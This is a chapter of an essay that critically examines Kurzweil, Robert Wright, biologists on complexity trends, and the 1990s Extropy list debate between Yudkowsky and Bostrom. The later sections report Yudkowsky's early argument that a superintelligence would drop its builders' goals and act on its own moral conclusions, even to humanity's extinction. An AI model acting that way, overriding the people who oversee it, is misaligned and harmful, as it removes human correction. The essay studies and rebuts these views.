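Kurzweil based his argument for the later epochs on what he called the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* describes two feedback loops. First, evolution uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. If the rate of progress is proportional to what already exists, capability grows exponentially, doubling over a fixed period. Second, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money and effort, so the doubling time can shrink.

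One of Kurzweil's examples is the internet, which had only tens of thousands of nodes, or servers, in the mid-1980s. Engineers were adding a few thousand a year, but the number was doubling every year. At that rate, 20,000 nodes would grow 1,024-fold in ten years, to about 20 million. Someone who expected engineers to keep adding 5,000 a year would have predicted 70,000. Kurzweil was right that people often make this mistake.

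Ten more doublings would have produced about 20 billion nodes by 2005, roughly three for every person on Earth. Surveys that year found several hundred million. Kurzweil accepted that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but argued that a new one then takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This has happened several times in computing, but the feedback loops don't guarantee that there will always be another replacement.

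Kurzweil extended his law of accelerating returns to all of history by plotting major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted the time until the next event against how long ago each event occurred, using logarithmic scales for both. The points fell close to a straight line, and did so again when he combined fifteen lists by different authors. He said the charts show order and complexity growing, but the axes show only dates and the time between events.

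The straight line could also come from the way people make lists. Historians remember recent events in more detail, so they name several from the last century and perhaps one from a billion years of early life. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the time left until the present, the line also implies that infinitely many events occur before the present, much as Tipler's computer performs infinitely many calculations before the end of time. The climax then falls on the day someone draws the chart, so a historian with the same habits in 1900 would have placed it in 1900.

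### Where goodness comes in

In the essay on accelerating returns, Kurzweil defined "order" as how well information fits a purpose, which in evolution is survival. By this definition, a more infectious virus has more order, so the growth of order is not moral progress. He added moral content in separate passages about religion. Late in *The Singularity Is Near*, as Steinhart quotes it, he wrote that evolution "moves inexorably toward our conception of God", though it never reaches this ideal. According to Wiley, the qualities Kurzweil had in mind were complexity, elegance, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love.

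The book's growth curves track quantities such as computing power, memory, the speed of DNA sequencing and the size of the internet. These are only indirectly connected with knowledge, since Kurzweil himself insisted that information is not knowledge and that the world is awash in information. Computing power also makes greater intelligence possible, though he acknowledged that other things matter too. None of the curves measures elegance, beauty, creativity or love. Faster computers can produce more music, for example, but the number of pieces doesn't measure their quality.

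In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published on Edge, Kurzweil argued that evolution leads to greater love because it has produced creatures with emotions, including the ability to love. Love did appear on Earth only with animals that had fairly complex brains, but hatred and cruelty appeared with them too, so the same reasoning would show that evolution is moving toward a devil. An ability also doesn't necessarily keep growing after it appears. There is no evidence that people today love their children more than people did in the Stone Age.

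To show how robust the curves are, Kurzweil wrote that two world wars, which killed about a hundred million people, had failed to make "the slightest dent" in the pace of technology. This is some evidence against reading the curves as moral progress, because a trend undisturbed by such events does not measure how well people treat one another.

Kurzweil presented much of this as a personal philosophy. In a dialogue in the book, Bill Gates tells him that his optimism is almost a religious faith. Kurzweil replies that people need a new religion, which should keep the old respect for conscious beings and add a respect for knowledge. These principles are reasonable, but the law of accelerating returns does not make anyone adopt them.

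### Kurzweil on danger

Kurzweil took danger more seriously than his talk of God suggests. He wrote that the Singularity would amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations, "so its full story has not yet been written". He told Lanier that no particular story of the twenty-first century is inevitable. He also rejected what the philosopher Max More called passive singularitarianism, the habit of neglecting present problems in the belief that future technology will solve them. But he worried about delay as well, because people die when new treatments are approved slowly. He predicted that most baby boomers would die too soon to receive the treatments that could extend their lives indefinitely.

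A chapter of the book deals with dangers from biotechnology, nanotechnology and "unfriendly" AI. Kurzweil thought nothing could give absolute protection against a hostile superintelligence. He put his hope in open, competitive development, in which each small step has to win acceptance in the market. He expected AI to reflect human values because it would grow out of human society and become part of people's bodies and brains. This is a reason to expect some resemblance between AI's values and ours, but human values include the destructive inclinations he had just warned about. The market also protects people only while they can still refuse a product.

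Kurzweil raised a further difficulty in one of the book's imaginary conversations. Molly, a woman from 2004, asks whether the minds of the sixth epoch will see biological humans as bacteria. George, a machine intelligence from 2048, assures her that he does not see her that way, but Molly's future self points out that George belongs only to the fifth epoch. Molly then recalls seeing artistic patterns in mould and admits wiping them away, and Kurzweil leaves her question unanswered.

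Kurzweil has changed little of his forecast since. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he has repeatedly predicted that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that merging with machines will increase human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. In 2010 he put the accuracy of his past predictions at 86 percent, though some independent estimates are much lower. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both dates, the six epochs and the law of accelerating returns. He became more specific about the risk from AI, distinguishing deliberate misuse from two kinds of misalignment, in which programmers give a system the wrong goal or the system learns harmful ways of pursuing the right one. He remained optimistic but treated both kinds of misalignment as technical problems that researchers still have to solve.

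## Robert Wright: evolution's pressure toward cooperation

Kurzweil's curves track what machines can do but don't show how anyone will treat anyone else. In *Nonzero* (2000), the journalist Robert Wright argued that people come to need one another more as their technology improves, which is a reason to expect them to treat one another better. He agreed with Teilhard that living things and human societies have grown more complex, but he explained this with natural selection and game theory rather than Teilhard's spiritual energies.

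### How a new tool widens cooperation

In a zero-sum game, such as tennis, one player gains only what the other loses. In a non-zero-sum interaction, both sides can gain or both can lose. In the book's introduction, which KurzweilAI reprinted as *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001), Wright gives the example of the Apollo 13 crew, who would either all get home or all die. Most dealings mix the two. A shopkeeper and a customer both want a sale but disagree about the price.

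Wright thinks one pattern recurs in history. A new technology lets people gain from dealing with one another in new ways, and they then develop social arrangements that secure the gain. One of his examples is the long net that the Shoshone of the American West used to catch rabbits. One family could not handle the net alone, so families that spent much of the year apart met for the hunt and accepted a leader.

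For example, suppose two families can each catch 3 rabbits a day alone. If they use the net together, they catch 12 and share them equally. The net takes both families to work, so a family that brings it when the other stays away catches nothing.

| Rabbits for the first and second family | Second family joins | Second family hunts alone |
|---|---|---|
| First family joins | 6 and 6 | 0 and 3 |
| First family hunts alone | 3 and 0 | 3 and 3 |

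Before the net, neither family could gain anything from the other. Now they can double their catch, but only if they trust each other. A family catches more on average by joining than by hunting alone only if the other family is more likely than not to come. Anything that makes this more likely, such as a leader or a custom of punishing families that stay away, helps both families catch more rabbits. Wright uses this reasoning to explain how a tool can lead to a more complex society.

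Competition spreads the new arrangement. Families that catch 6 rabbits each can raise more children than families that catch 3, and their neighbours must copy them or risk losing their hunting grounds. Wright follows the pattern from villages to chiefdoms, states and world trade. He also finds it in biology. Genes in one body are in much the same position as the Apollo crew, because none of them gets copied if the body dies young. Selection therefore favours genes that work together.

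In Wright's account, nobody has to know where history is going. The families want rabbits, and a larger society is a by-product. The trend toward larger societies therefore lasts only as long as larger groups have something to gain. Wright calls the result "destiny", but he means that it is very likely, just as a poppy seed is destined to become a poppy even though some seeds end up on bagels, and he adds that we could still blow up the world.

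In *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review of *Nonzero*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote that Wright did an "astonishingly effective job" of finding direction in history. The last ten thousand years support Wright's view, since most people once lived in small bands and now live in states that trade across the world. The biological half of his argument is harder to establish.

### What biologists have found about trends

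Wright's best support in biology is *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. The book describes a series of changes in which things that had reproduced separately became able to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into chromosomes, a free-living bacterium became the mitochondrion that powers our cells, and single cells formed animals. These unions last because something keeps the parts from competing. Almost every animal grows from one cell, for example, so its cells are genetically nearly identical and gain little by outbreeding one another, although cancer develops when this control fails.

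Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no theoretical reason for lineages to grow more complex over time, and no evidence that lineages generally do. Some transitions seem to happen easily, since multicellular life evolved more than twenty times. But the complex cells that make up all animals and plants apparently evolved only once, well over a billion years after life began. Nobody can tell from a single case whether that step was bound to happen, but Wright's argument depends on it having been very likely.

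The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life could have produced complex creatures without any tendency toward complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so at first it could become more complex but not much simpler. Gould compared this to a drunk who staggers between a wall and a gutter. Every step is random, but the drunk ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks the other way.

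The table shows 16 lineages that start at level 1, the lowest possible level of complexity. At each step, half the lineages at every level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay.

| Step | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
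| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |

The highest level of complexity rises from 1 to 5 and the average more than doubles, although nothing favours complexity. Most lineages stay near the wall of minimum complexity, as bacteria have. Complexity increases slowly this way, because a random walk takes about four times as long to get twice as far.

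Daniel McShea, a palaeobiologist at Duke University, calls a trend of this kind passive. In a driven trend, increases outnumber decreases even among lineages far from the wall. Biologists can tell the two apart by comparing ancestors with their descendants, and the results are mixed. McShea measured the backbones of mammals and found no bias toward greater complexity. In 2008 Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues found that many separate lines of crustaceans had evolved more specialised sets of limbs, which looks driven.

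Wright thinks arms races drive the trend. Writing on Beliefnet (2002), he accused Gould of obscuring evolution's directionality and offered the bombardier beetle as an example. It keeps a chemical mix and a catalyst in separate compartments and combines them into a scalding spray when something attacks it. Some predators have found ways round this. The grasshopper mouse, for example, pushes the beetle's rear into the sand and eats it from the other end. Contests like these can make both sides more elaborate, but they stop when a better weapon would do its owner more harm than good. Selection also often favours simplicity, as in tapeworms, which have lost the gut their ancestors had.

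In 2023 the mineralogist Robert Hazen, the astrobiologist Michael Wong and seven colleagues proposed a law that the functional information of a system increases whenever many different arrangements undergo selection for some function. The law would cover minerals and stars as well as living things. Functional information measures how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to do a given job well. For example, if one random RNA molecule in a thousand can bind to a certain target, binding takes about 10 bits, and if only one in a million can bind tightly, tight binding takes about 20.

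The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein replied in the same journal that evolution is not driven toward greater information or complexity. Other critics complained that nobody can calculate functional information for anything as complicated as a cell, which makes the law hard to test. Even if the law is true, it helps Wright less than it seems to, because the function can be anything that selection rewards, not just intelligence or cooperation. A virus gains functional information when it becomes better at infecting people, and the tapeworm perhaps did too when it became better at living in other animals' guts.

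The evidence therefore supports a rising upper limit on complexity, along with driven trends in some groups of organisms, but it does not show that intelligent life was nearly certain to appear.

### Does the direction point to a purpose?

Wright treats purpose as a separate and more speculative question. In his Metanexus summary of *Nonzero*, he imagines a long-lived extraterrestrial who watches the Earth for a billion years and prunes the tree of life. Flight evolves again after she wipes out everything that flies, and clever animals eventually return after she wipes out the cleverest. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite had proposed that persistence toward a goal under varying conditions is a sign of purpose. Wright noticed that a river flowing round a hill would pass this test, so he added that the system must adjust by processing information. He thinks natural selection does so, since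 the spread or loss of genes reflects what the environment is like. He calls this evidence of purpose but not proof.

The regrowth is weaker evidence than it looks, because complexity also regrows in Gould's random walk. If the extraterrestrial removed every lineage above level 2 after the fourth step, two of the survivors would reach level 3 at the next step. The information is weak evidence too. A plant uses information about light to grow toward it, but natural selection uses information about survival. It simplifies a tapeworm as readily as it enlarges a brain, and nothing corrects the course when life becomes less complex.

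Wright (2016), in *Evolution and Higher Purpose*, compares life on Earth to a squirrel's egg. The egg develops into an intricate animal because natural selection shaped the egg. Life on Earth has likewise developed from simple beginnings into an intricate whole, with a web of information technology that resembles a brain. He suggests that the first living things may have been a kind of seed designed by something, though not necessarily by a god or even a being.

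Wright reported on Beliefnet that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a well-known atheist, had accepted an argument of this kind in a filmed conversation. Dennett denied this in a reply on the same site, writing that the growth of life shows no signs that natural selection has optimised it, and that it happens simply "because it can happen". The lack of such signs is the main difficulty for the argument. Squirrels' eggs are good at becoming squirrels because countless less successful eggs left no descendants, but nobody knows of any rival biospheres that competed with ours and left fewer offspring.

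The biologist Jerry Coyne objected in *Robert Wright in the NYT* (2016), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, that Wright seems to think a purpose becomes more probable once people admit that it is logically possible. This is not quite fair, since Wright also points to a resemblance between evolution and the growth of an organism. But to judge how strongly that resemblance supports a purpose, we would need to know how often undesigned planets look like this one, and people have examined the history of life on only one planet.

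Wright also sees a hint of purpose in consciousness. Many scientists explain a hand's withdrawal from a flame entirely through nerves and muscles, so the feeling of pain has no effect. Natural selection would then not explain why feelings exist, although without them nothing in life would matter. In 2016 he conceded that feelings must have some effect in humans, since people talk about them. But if feelings can affect speech, they may also help to move a hand, and selection could have favoured them as it does other useful traits. Wright also grants that consciousness is morally neutral, because a world without feelings would contain no cruelty either.

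### Stewart and Smart

In *Evolution's Arrow*, published the same year as *Nonzero*, the Australian writer John Stewart (2000) took a similar view of evolution's direction. He argued that evolution repeatedly organises selfish parts so that each does best by serving the group, as a firm does by sharing profits with its employees. Cooperation once extended about a millionth of a metre, across an early cell, and now extends around the planet. Stewart wrote that cooperators will inherit the Earth and eventually the universe.

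Stewart was more careful than most believers in evolutionary progress not to equate it with goodness. He said at the start that evolution progresses "in evolutionary terms, not in human terms", meaning that organisms get better at surviving. An animal that terrorises its own kind to get more food may have progressed in this sense. Nation states proved superior to tribes by replacing them, though Stewart thought that people in tribes had arguably led happier lives. Yet he also wanted the direction of evolution to guide how people live, and in a later paper he wrote that beyond a certain point the evolutionary process will continue only if humanity commits itself to driving it forward. Moore's objection to Spencer applies here. If progress means only success at surviving, people need some further reason to devote their lives to it.

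In *The Goodness of the Universe*, the American futurist John Smart (2021) does claim that networks become more ethical and empathic as they grow more complex, and that machine life will be more ethical than biological life could ever be. He compares the universe to a developing organism and suggests that it may reproduce. That would supply the ancestors missing from Wright's analogy, but there is no evidence for it. Smart relies on authors such as Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined over human history, to support the claim that goodness grows. That decline is disputed. If it happened, better institutions might explain it, and it cannot show how greater intelligence affects a mind's values, because human brains hardly changed during that time. Smart acknowledges that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

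Starting in 1999, the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev used a radio telescope in Ukraine to send greetings to nearby stars without asking anyone's permission. According to Smart, Zaitsev believed that anyone able to receive them would be morally better than us. The writer David Brin, who debated him in 2010, wanted an international discussion before anyone sent such messages. Smart sympathised with Zaitsev's belief but thought Brin's position was the most helpful.

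### Who gains from cooperation

Wright describes how often people have cooperated in order to fight. Greek cities massacred and enslaved one another's citizens, but began to treat each other better when they needed allies against the Persians. He quotes the biologist Richard Alexander's remark that friendship within a group goes with enmity between groups, and jokes that the universe seems to have a law of "conservation of antipathy". In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, *The Evolution of God*, he applied the same thinking to religion, arguing that a faith becomes exclusive and violent when its members think they can gain only at outsiders' expense.

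He gives two reasons to hope that this law is lapsing. Trade draws people together without a common enemy, since they have reason not to attack those who make the goods they buy. And as society becomes global, people increasingly unite against threats such as environmental damage. In an experiment at a summer camp, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif split boys into two teams and had them compete until they fought. They made friends after they had to cooperate to restore the camp's water supply and get a broken-down truck moving. Both effects are real but limited. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and the boys were equals who could not get the truck moving without one another.

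Even a very productive partnership can be unjust. If the stronger family in the rabbit hunt can stop the weaker one from leaving, it can take 11 of the 12 rabbits. The total is as large as before, so the pair will still outcompete families that hunt alone. Wright accepts that such parasitism is common but thinks mutual benefit outweighs it in the long run. This is a claim about history that does not follow from the logic of the game. The major transitions also give mixed evidence about how the parts fare. Mitochondria have prospered inside larger cells, but they have lost most of their genes and cannot live anywhere else.

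If one family gets a machine that can hold the other end of the net, that family can catch 12 rabbits without help and would give up 6 by sharing equally. Economists rightly point out that trade can still benefit both sides when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does comparatively well. But the stronger side gains from trade only while the weaker one produces more than its upkeep costs. Horses and mules could pull loads as well as ever when tractors and trucks replaced them, yet their number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

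*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, splits the economist Scott Sumner's suggestion that intelligence generally makes agents more ethical into two claims, which Wright's optimistic readers tend not to distinguish. The first is that cooperators will dominate the future, which the post gives a probability of more than 90 percent. The second is that they will cooperate with humans, in which the post expresses much less confidence. People know that factory-farmed chickens suffer, but their response seems to depend mainly on the cost. If that is typical, humans might fare tolerably well among machines with resources to spare, but they could not count on the machines' intelligence to protect them.

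### *The God Test*

Wright (2026) returned to these questions in June with *The God Test*, which begins with his 1983 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose work on neural networks later made modern AI possible. Wright had assumed that programmers would have to tell a machine what words mean. Language models instead learned this by predicting text, and he concludes that people have built "machines that invent machines that think". He compares their training to natural selection because it reproduces in months some abilities that took evolution a very long time to produce. The comparison is loose, since a training algorithm calculates which way to adjust each connection, while mutations are random.

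Wright uses Teilhard's idea of the noosphere, a planetary mind, to describe the future. Teilhard did not foresee computers that might rival human brains, and Wright argues that AIs will increasingly serve as neurons of this mind alongside humans. AIs make global coordination more necessary, because a country cannot protect itself alone against an engineered plague or a self-copying hacking program. They also make the global brain more dangerous to build. Wright remarks that some global brains would be great to be part of and others would be miserable. Since AIs may not need humans, the mutual dependence that drove cooperation in *Nonzero* no longer guarantees humans a good place in the global brain.

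Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discussed the meaning of the book's title on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law. One meaning is that people may build something with godlike power and will need it to treat them well. But Wright mainly has in mind the bargain God offers in parts of the Bible, in which people can be saved if they mend their ways. He thinks humanity faces such a test whether or not the universe has a purpose, and he leaves most of his discussion of purpose to an appendix.

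In 2000 Wright already wrote that humanity faced a test, but judging by history, he expected turmoil to give way to a calmer and better organised world. He no longer predicts this. In *Robert Wright wrestles with the magnitude—and morality—of AI*, he told Audible that success is necessary, but that he does not claim it is highly likely. His theory suggests why history is a poor guide. Societies that cooperated badly used to lose out to others that cooperated better, so the species could learn from their failures, but a global society has no neighbours to replace it if it fails.

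Wright wants AI companies to slow down so that people have time to adapt, and he regards the delay that regulation would cause as an advantage. He also wants more international governance, kept as decentralised as possible because no rival state would be left to check a world dictatorship. In the interview *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he called treating AI as an existential race with China a "suicidal ideology". If both countries see the race as zero-sum and believe that the first to build a superintelligence will dominate the other, whichever is slightly behind has a reason to attack before it is too late, which could be disastrous for both.

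The end of the book is about psychology. Wright thinks nations will not reach such agreements unless people get better at cognitive empathy, by which he means understanding how things look to someone else, without necessarily sharing their feelings or agreeing with them. He recommends mindfulness meditation as one way to learn it, and hopes AI assistants can help people see past their own biases.

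Several reviewers agreed with Wright about the dangers of AI but doubted his solutions. Publishers Weekly's *The God Test* (2026) called the book "intriguing but unconvincing" and its solutions overly simplistic. Undark's *Book Review* (2026) noted a "curious dissonance" in asking AI models to save people from dangers that AI models create. This need not be a contradiction, since one system can help where another does harm, but Wright himself warns that commercial assistants tend to flatter their users. The critic George Scialabba (2026) found the book a little preachy and its case for international governance obvious, but pointed out that equally obvious cases for nuclear disarmament and limits on greenhouse gases had achieved little. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* praised Wright's faith in humanity but called for resistance and democratic control instead of accommodation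 to AI.

The reviewer for The New Republic rejected the whole evolutionary story as "mostly hokum" because bacteria, worms and crabs are still here and many simple creatures evolved recently. This refutes the idea that all life grows more complex, but Wright acknowledges that many species stay simple for a long time and that some become simpler. He claims that the average and maximum complexity of species tend to rise, which can happen while bacteria and worms survive. The reviewer's stronger objection is to Wright's hope that a shared threat will unite humanity. Nuclear weapons have threatened everyone for eighty years and, in the reviewer's opinion, have made people neither wiser nor more cooperative. That goes a little too far, since treaties helped to reduce the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. But this reduction followed a four-decade arms race,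 and governments could count missiles in silos far more easily than they can check what a rival is training in its data centres.

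## The singularitarians of the 1990s and what they took from Omega Point ideas

Wright thought people would treat one another better as they came to need one another more. In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American still in his teens, had a different reason for optimism. He argued that moral questions have true answers, and that a mind far more intelligent than ours would discover them and act on them whether or not it needed anyone. He later abandoned this view and helped found the field of AI risk research.

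Yudkowsky made his case on the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992 to promote an optimistic and, at first, strongly libertarian form of transhumanism. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also posted there, recalls in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s. Members of the list also discussed Tipler, so its archive shows which Omega Point ideas some of them adopted and which they did not.

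### An interim meaning of life

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, told the list how he had reached his position. He grew up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's humorous book about early transhumanists, and dreamed of uploading his mind and walking through his favourite fantasy worlds. Then he borrowed a library book of Vinge's stories, in which Vinge remarked that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will "pass beyond our understanding". Yudkowsky immediately thought Vinge was right, and then realised how he would spend the rest of his life.

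Yudkowsky (1996) announced the web essay "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites*, a post from that November. The essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. It was interim because Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to find the real meaning.

The essay also argued that readers could not understand minds greater than their own, and that discussing life after the singularity was futile. Yet Yudkowsky was sure at the time that the "Powers", Vinge's name for superintelligences in his fiction, would be ethical, and he concluded that he would survive and become one of them. Vinge had started from the same premise without reaching these reassuring conclusions. If nobody can foresee what these minds will think, a prediction that they will be good needs a strong argument, and Yudkowsky tried to supply one in 1998.

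### Why a superintelligence would drop arbitrary goals

*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) discussed a "seed AI", a program that would start the chain of improvements Good had described by rewriting its own code. The process stalls if the gains in intelligence shrink too quickly, and runs away if each gain produces another at least as large. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to stall while it could only tune its existing parts, and to quickly surpass human intelligence once it understood its own design. It would rebuild itself repeatedly along the way, and he asked which of its goals would survive.

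"Truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies," Yudkowsky answered, and he considered questions of morality to be questions of truth. If programmers impose a goal, the mind may lose it during any redesign and will then have no reason to restore it, because nothing else the mind knows supports it. But if a goal follows from the facts, the mind can work it out again. Yudkowsky gave an 85 percent chance that there is some cutoff beyond which "logical" goals are certain to win, at least in any seed AI that humans could design. He thought they would almost certainly win even without a cutoff.

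The argument needs four premises:

1. Moral questions have true answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind can discover these answers.
3. A mind that keeps redesigning itself will lose any goal it cannot justify.
4. A mind that knows what is right will do it.

If all four are true, a superintelligence will do what is right whatever goals its builders gave it. Moore had asked Spencer for this kind of separate argument, one that explains why greater intelligence should bring greater goodness.

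Philosophers are divided on the first premise. The second is reasonable if the first is true. The third has some force, because if each redesign carries a 1 percent chance of losing an unsupported goal, the goal has only about a 5 percent chance of surviving 300 redesigns. But a mind that wanted to keep the goal could check its work. If it reduced the risk to one in a million per redesign, the goal would have a 99.97 percent chance of surviving all 300. Even when a goal does disappear, this reasoning doesn't show that the change is an improvement.

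Yudkowsky pointed out that intelligent humans have often replaced the goals evolution gave them with their own. Monks who take vows of celibacy are an example. But people who reject evolution's goals have adopted many different ones, so this is evidence that goals can change, not that they converge.

Yudkowsky also treated goals too much like beliefs. A mind has reason to correct a false belief because it leads to wrong expectations, but goals don't involve predictions. He mocked transhumanists who thought their future selves would still enjoy chocolate, but learning why evolution gave people a taste for sugar doesn't show that liking chocolate is a mistake.

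The fourth premise is the weakest. In December 1998 Yudkowsky told the list that he thought a superintelligence would do what is right, but he offered little support beyond saying he could not see what else it would do. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a later essay about his own errors, he explains that he had thought of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound by it. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motivation to do it. Even if no human can, a machine might be built differently. Without the fourth premise, a mind that shed its arbitrary goals would have nothing to put in their place. Yudkowsky did consider a mind without goals, and gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence becoming certain that nothing has value and stopping.

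### The calculation behind the hurry

Yudkowsky also thought he could show that people who were unsure about morality should still build a superintelligence. In the 1997 version of the argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he argued that if life is meaningless, every choice is worth zero, so that possibility cannot affect which choice is best. If life does have a meaning, people have argued about it for so long that the problem is probably too hard for them, and they need a superintelligence to solve it.

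He answered the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity by arguing that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing is right, in which case there can be no objection to building one. He left out the possibility that it might do so even though this was wrong. The table shows why the omission matters, using invented values for each outcome.

| | Build a superintelligence | Do not build one |
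|---|---|---|
| Nothing has value | 0 | 0 |
| Some things have value, and it promotes them | 100 | 20 |
| Some things have value, and it ignores them | 0 | 20 |

The possibility that nothing has value cancels out, however likely it is, but the possibility of an indifferent superintelligence does not. With these numbers, building a superintelligence is the better choice only if it has more than a 20 percent chance of promoting what has value, assuming that something does. The calculation cannot replace the argument that a superintelligence would be moral, because it depends on how strong that argument is.

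Yudkowsky was also in a hurry because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology, machines that could build weapons atom by atom. In March 1999 he thought the most realistic date for such a war was before 2015, while the most realistic date for a runaway seed AI was 2020. He gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving, so he was not picky about which kind of singularity he would accept. His reasoning is sound if the fear is justified. If not building a superintelligence is worth only 5 in the table instead of 20, building one is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 5 percent. But 2015 passed without a nanotechnology war, and nobody has yet built such weapons.

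Den Otter, a member of the list who cared mainly about personal survival, answered that people could escape such a war by moving to Mars. Den Otter thought a superintelligence was much more dangerous than nanotechnology, because it would be unpredictable and everyone else would be completely at its mercy. Den Otter concluded that a rational person should do almost anything to delay the singularity until they could become the superintelligence themselves. This plan takes the danger seriously, but it would not help the rest of humanity, since only one person can be first.

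### The right thing might be our extinction

By 1998 Yudkowsky had stopped promising that humans would survive. He still expected superintelligences to be ethical, but he admitted in *Singularity Analysis* to having had no idea what "ethical" meant. He thought the ultimate good might require taking humanity apart for its atoms. His best guess was that the feeling of pleasure had objective value, but he was not confident of this.

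Yudkowsky thought humanity's fate depended on whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would value us, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed our atoms and did not value us, we would die. If they valued us, we would become superintelligences too, or live in simulated worlds until we were ready to grow up. If they neither needed our atoms nor valued us, they would probably leave us alone or give us all the computing capacity we wanted. He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and that the arguments changed every month.

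He accepted the worst of these outcomes. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he wrote that his only reward might be a painful death for himself, those he loved and the whole human race. He asked, "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater?" and added that humanity would certainly die within a billion years anyway. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) called this outcome the "Shiva-Singularity" and thought dying for something better was much less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war.

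In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he wanted to serve the ultimate good, and hoped it would turn out to be what he called Apotheosis, endless growth for every human being. But he claimed that his dedication to the singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of these outcomes varied anywhere between 0 and 90 percent.

Yudkowsky therefore accepted the goodness claim without the beneficiary claim. This is consistent, but people would have to accept their own deaths for a good that he admitted he could not describe. They would also have to trust that the machine had identified that good correctly, since he thought humans were not intelligent enough to check.

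### Bostrom: knowing what is good and wanting to do it

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association earlier in 1998. On 4 December he wrote that Yudkowsky's argument was interesting but unsound. He first objected to the claim that nobody knows what the objective morality is, which Yudkowsky considered necessary for any rational debate about it. Yudkowsky replied that he had never seen a rational debate in which even one side was absolutely convinced. Bostrom said that he had often rationally debated positions he thought he knew to be correct, and that people can know something without being 100 percent certain of it. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that his claim was about human nature. He allowed that Bostrom might be right, but preferred to play it safe.

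The more important disagreement was about motivation. Yudkowsky had written that if something is truly the moral thing to do, we can rely on superintelligences to be bound by the same reasoning. He thought it would be a real problem if they were not, but saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

Bostrom was not at all certain that superintelligence implied morality. Some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise what is good and bad, but that whether it acted on this knowledge would depend on how altruistic it was. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, preferably linked to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

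Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the builders chose the wrong values, or if those values conflicted with what the machine worked out for itself. The machine might try to remove the source of the conflict. He also asked Bostrom to define "human". If the definition were too rigid, a machine devoted to human survival might keep people alive for an unimaginably long time, ignoring their screams and forbidding them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom.

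These examples reflected Yudkowsky's general worry about mistakes in the initial design, which he thought would either cancel out or grow. He hoped they would cancel out in a machine that looked for correct answers, because it would keep moving toward the truth. In a machine driven by fixed goals, they might build up as it became more intelligent. He gave built-in goals a 1 percent chance of producing a paradise when the alternative was extermination, and even that would require a ban on enhancing human intelligence. People who wanted to enhance themselves would need to impose the same goals on their own minds, which would reduce the chance by another factor of a hundred.

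Bostrom had also said that people would want to make sure the machines were kind to them, whether or not this was moral. Yudkowsky replied that doing so would be as immoral as torturing children to death. He compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that he wanted to climb onto the truck as early as possible and "try to get into the driver's seat". He argued that humans would not need to spell out their morality in full, because a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words such as "good" and "right" and how they intended to apply them. It would also need a strong desire to live by that morality. He admitted that getting it wrong could be disastrous, but he thought the risk of Yudkowsky's nightmare was slim and that safeguards could reduce it. For example, the builders could allow humans or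 their descendants to overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision.

Bostrom thought people should favour human survival because they want to survive, even if doing so were slightly immoral. He said he would not vote to "engineer our own martyrdom", and argued that the universe has enough resources to support a few humans who refuse to upload. He also recommended protecting humans as a kind of moral insurance, because if human life turned out to have great value, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

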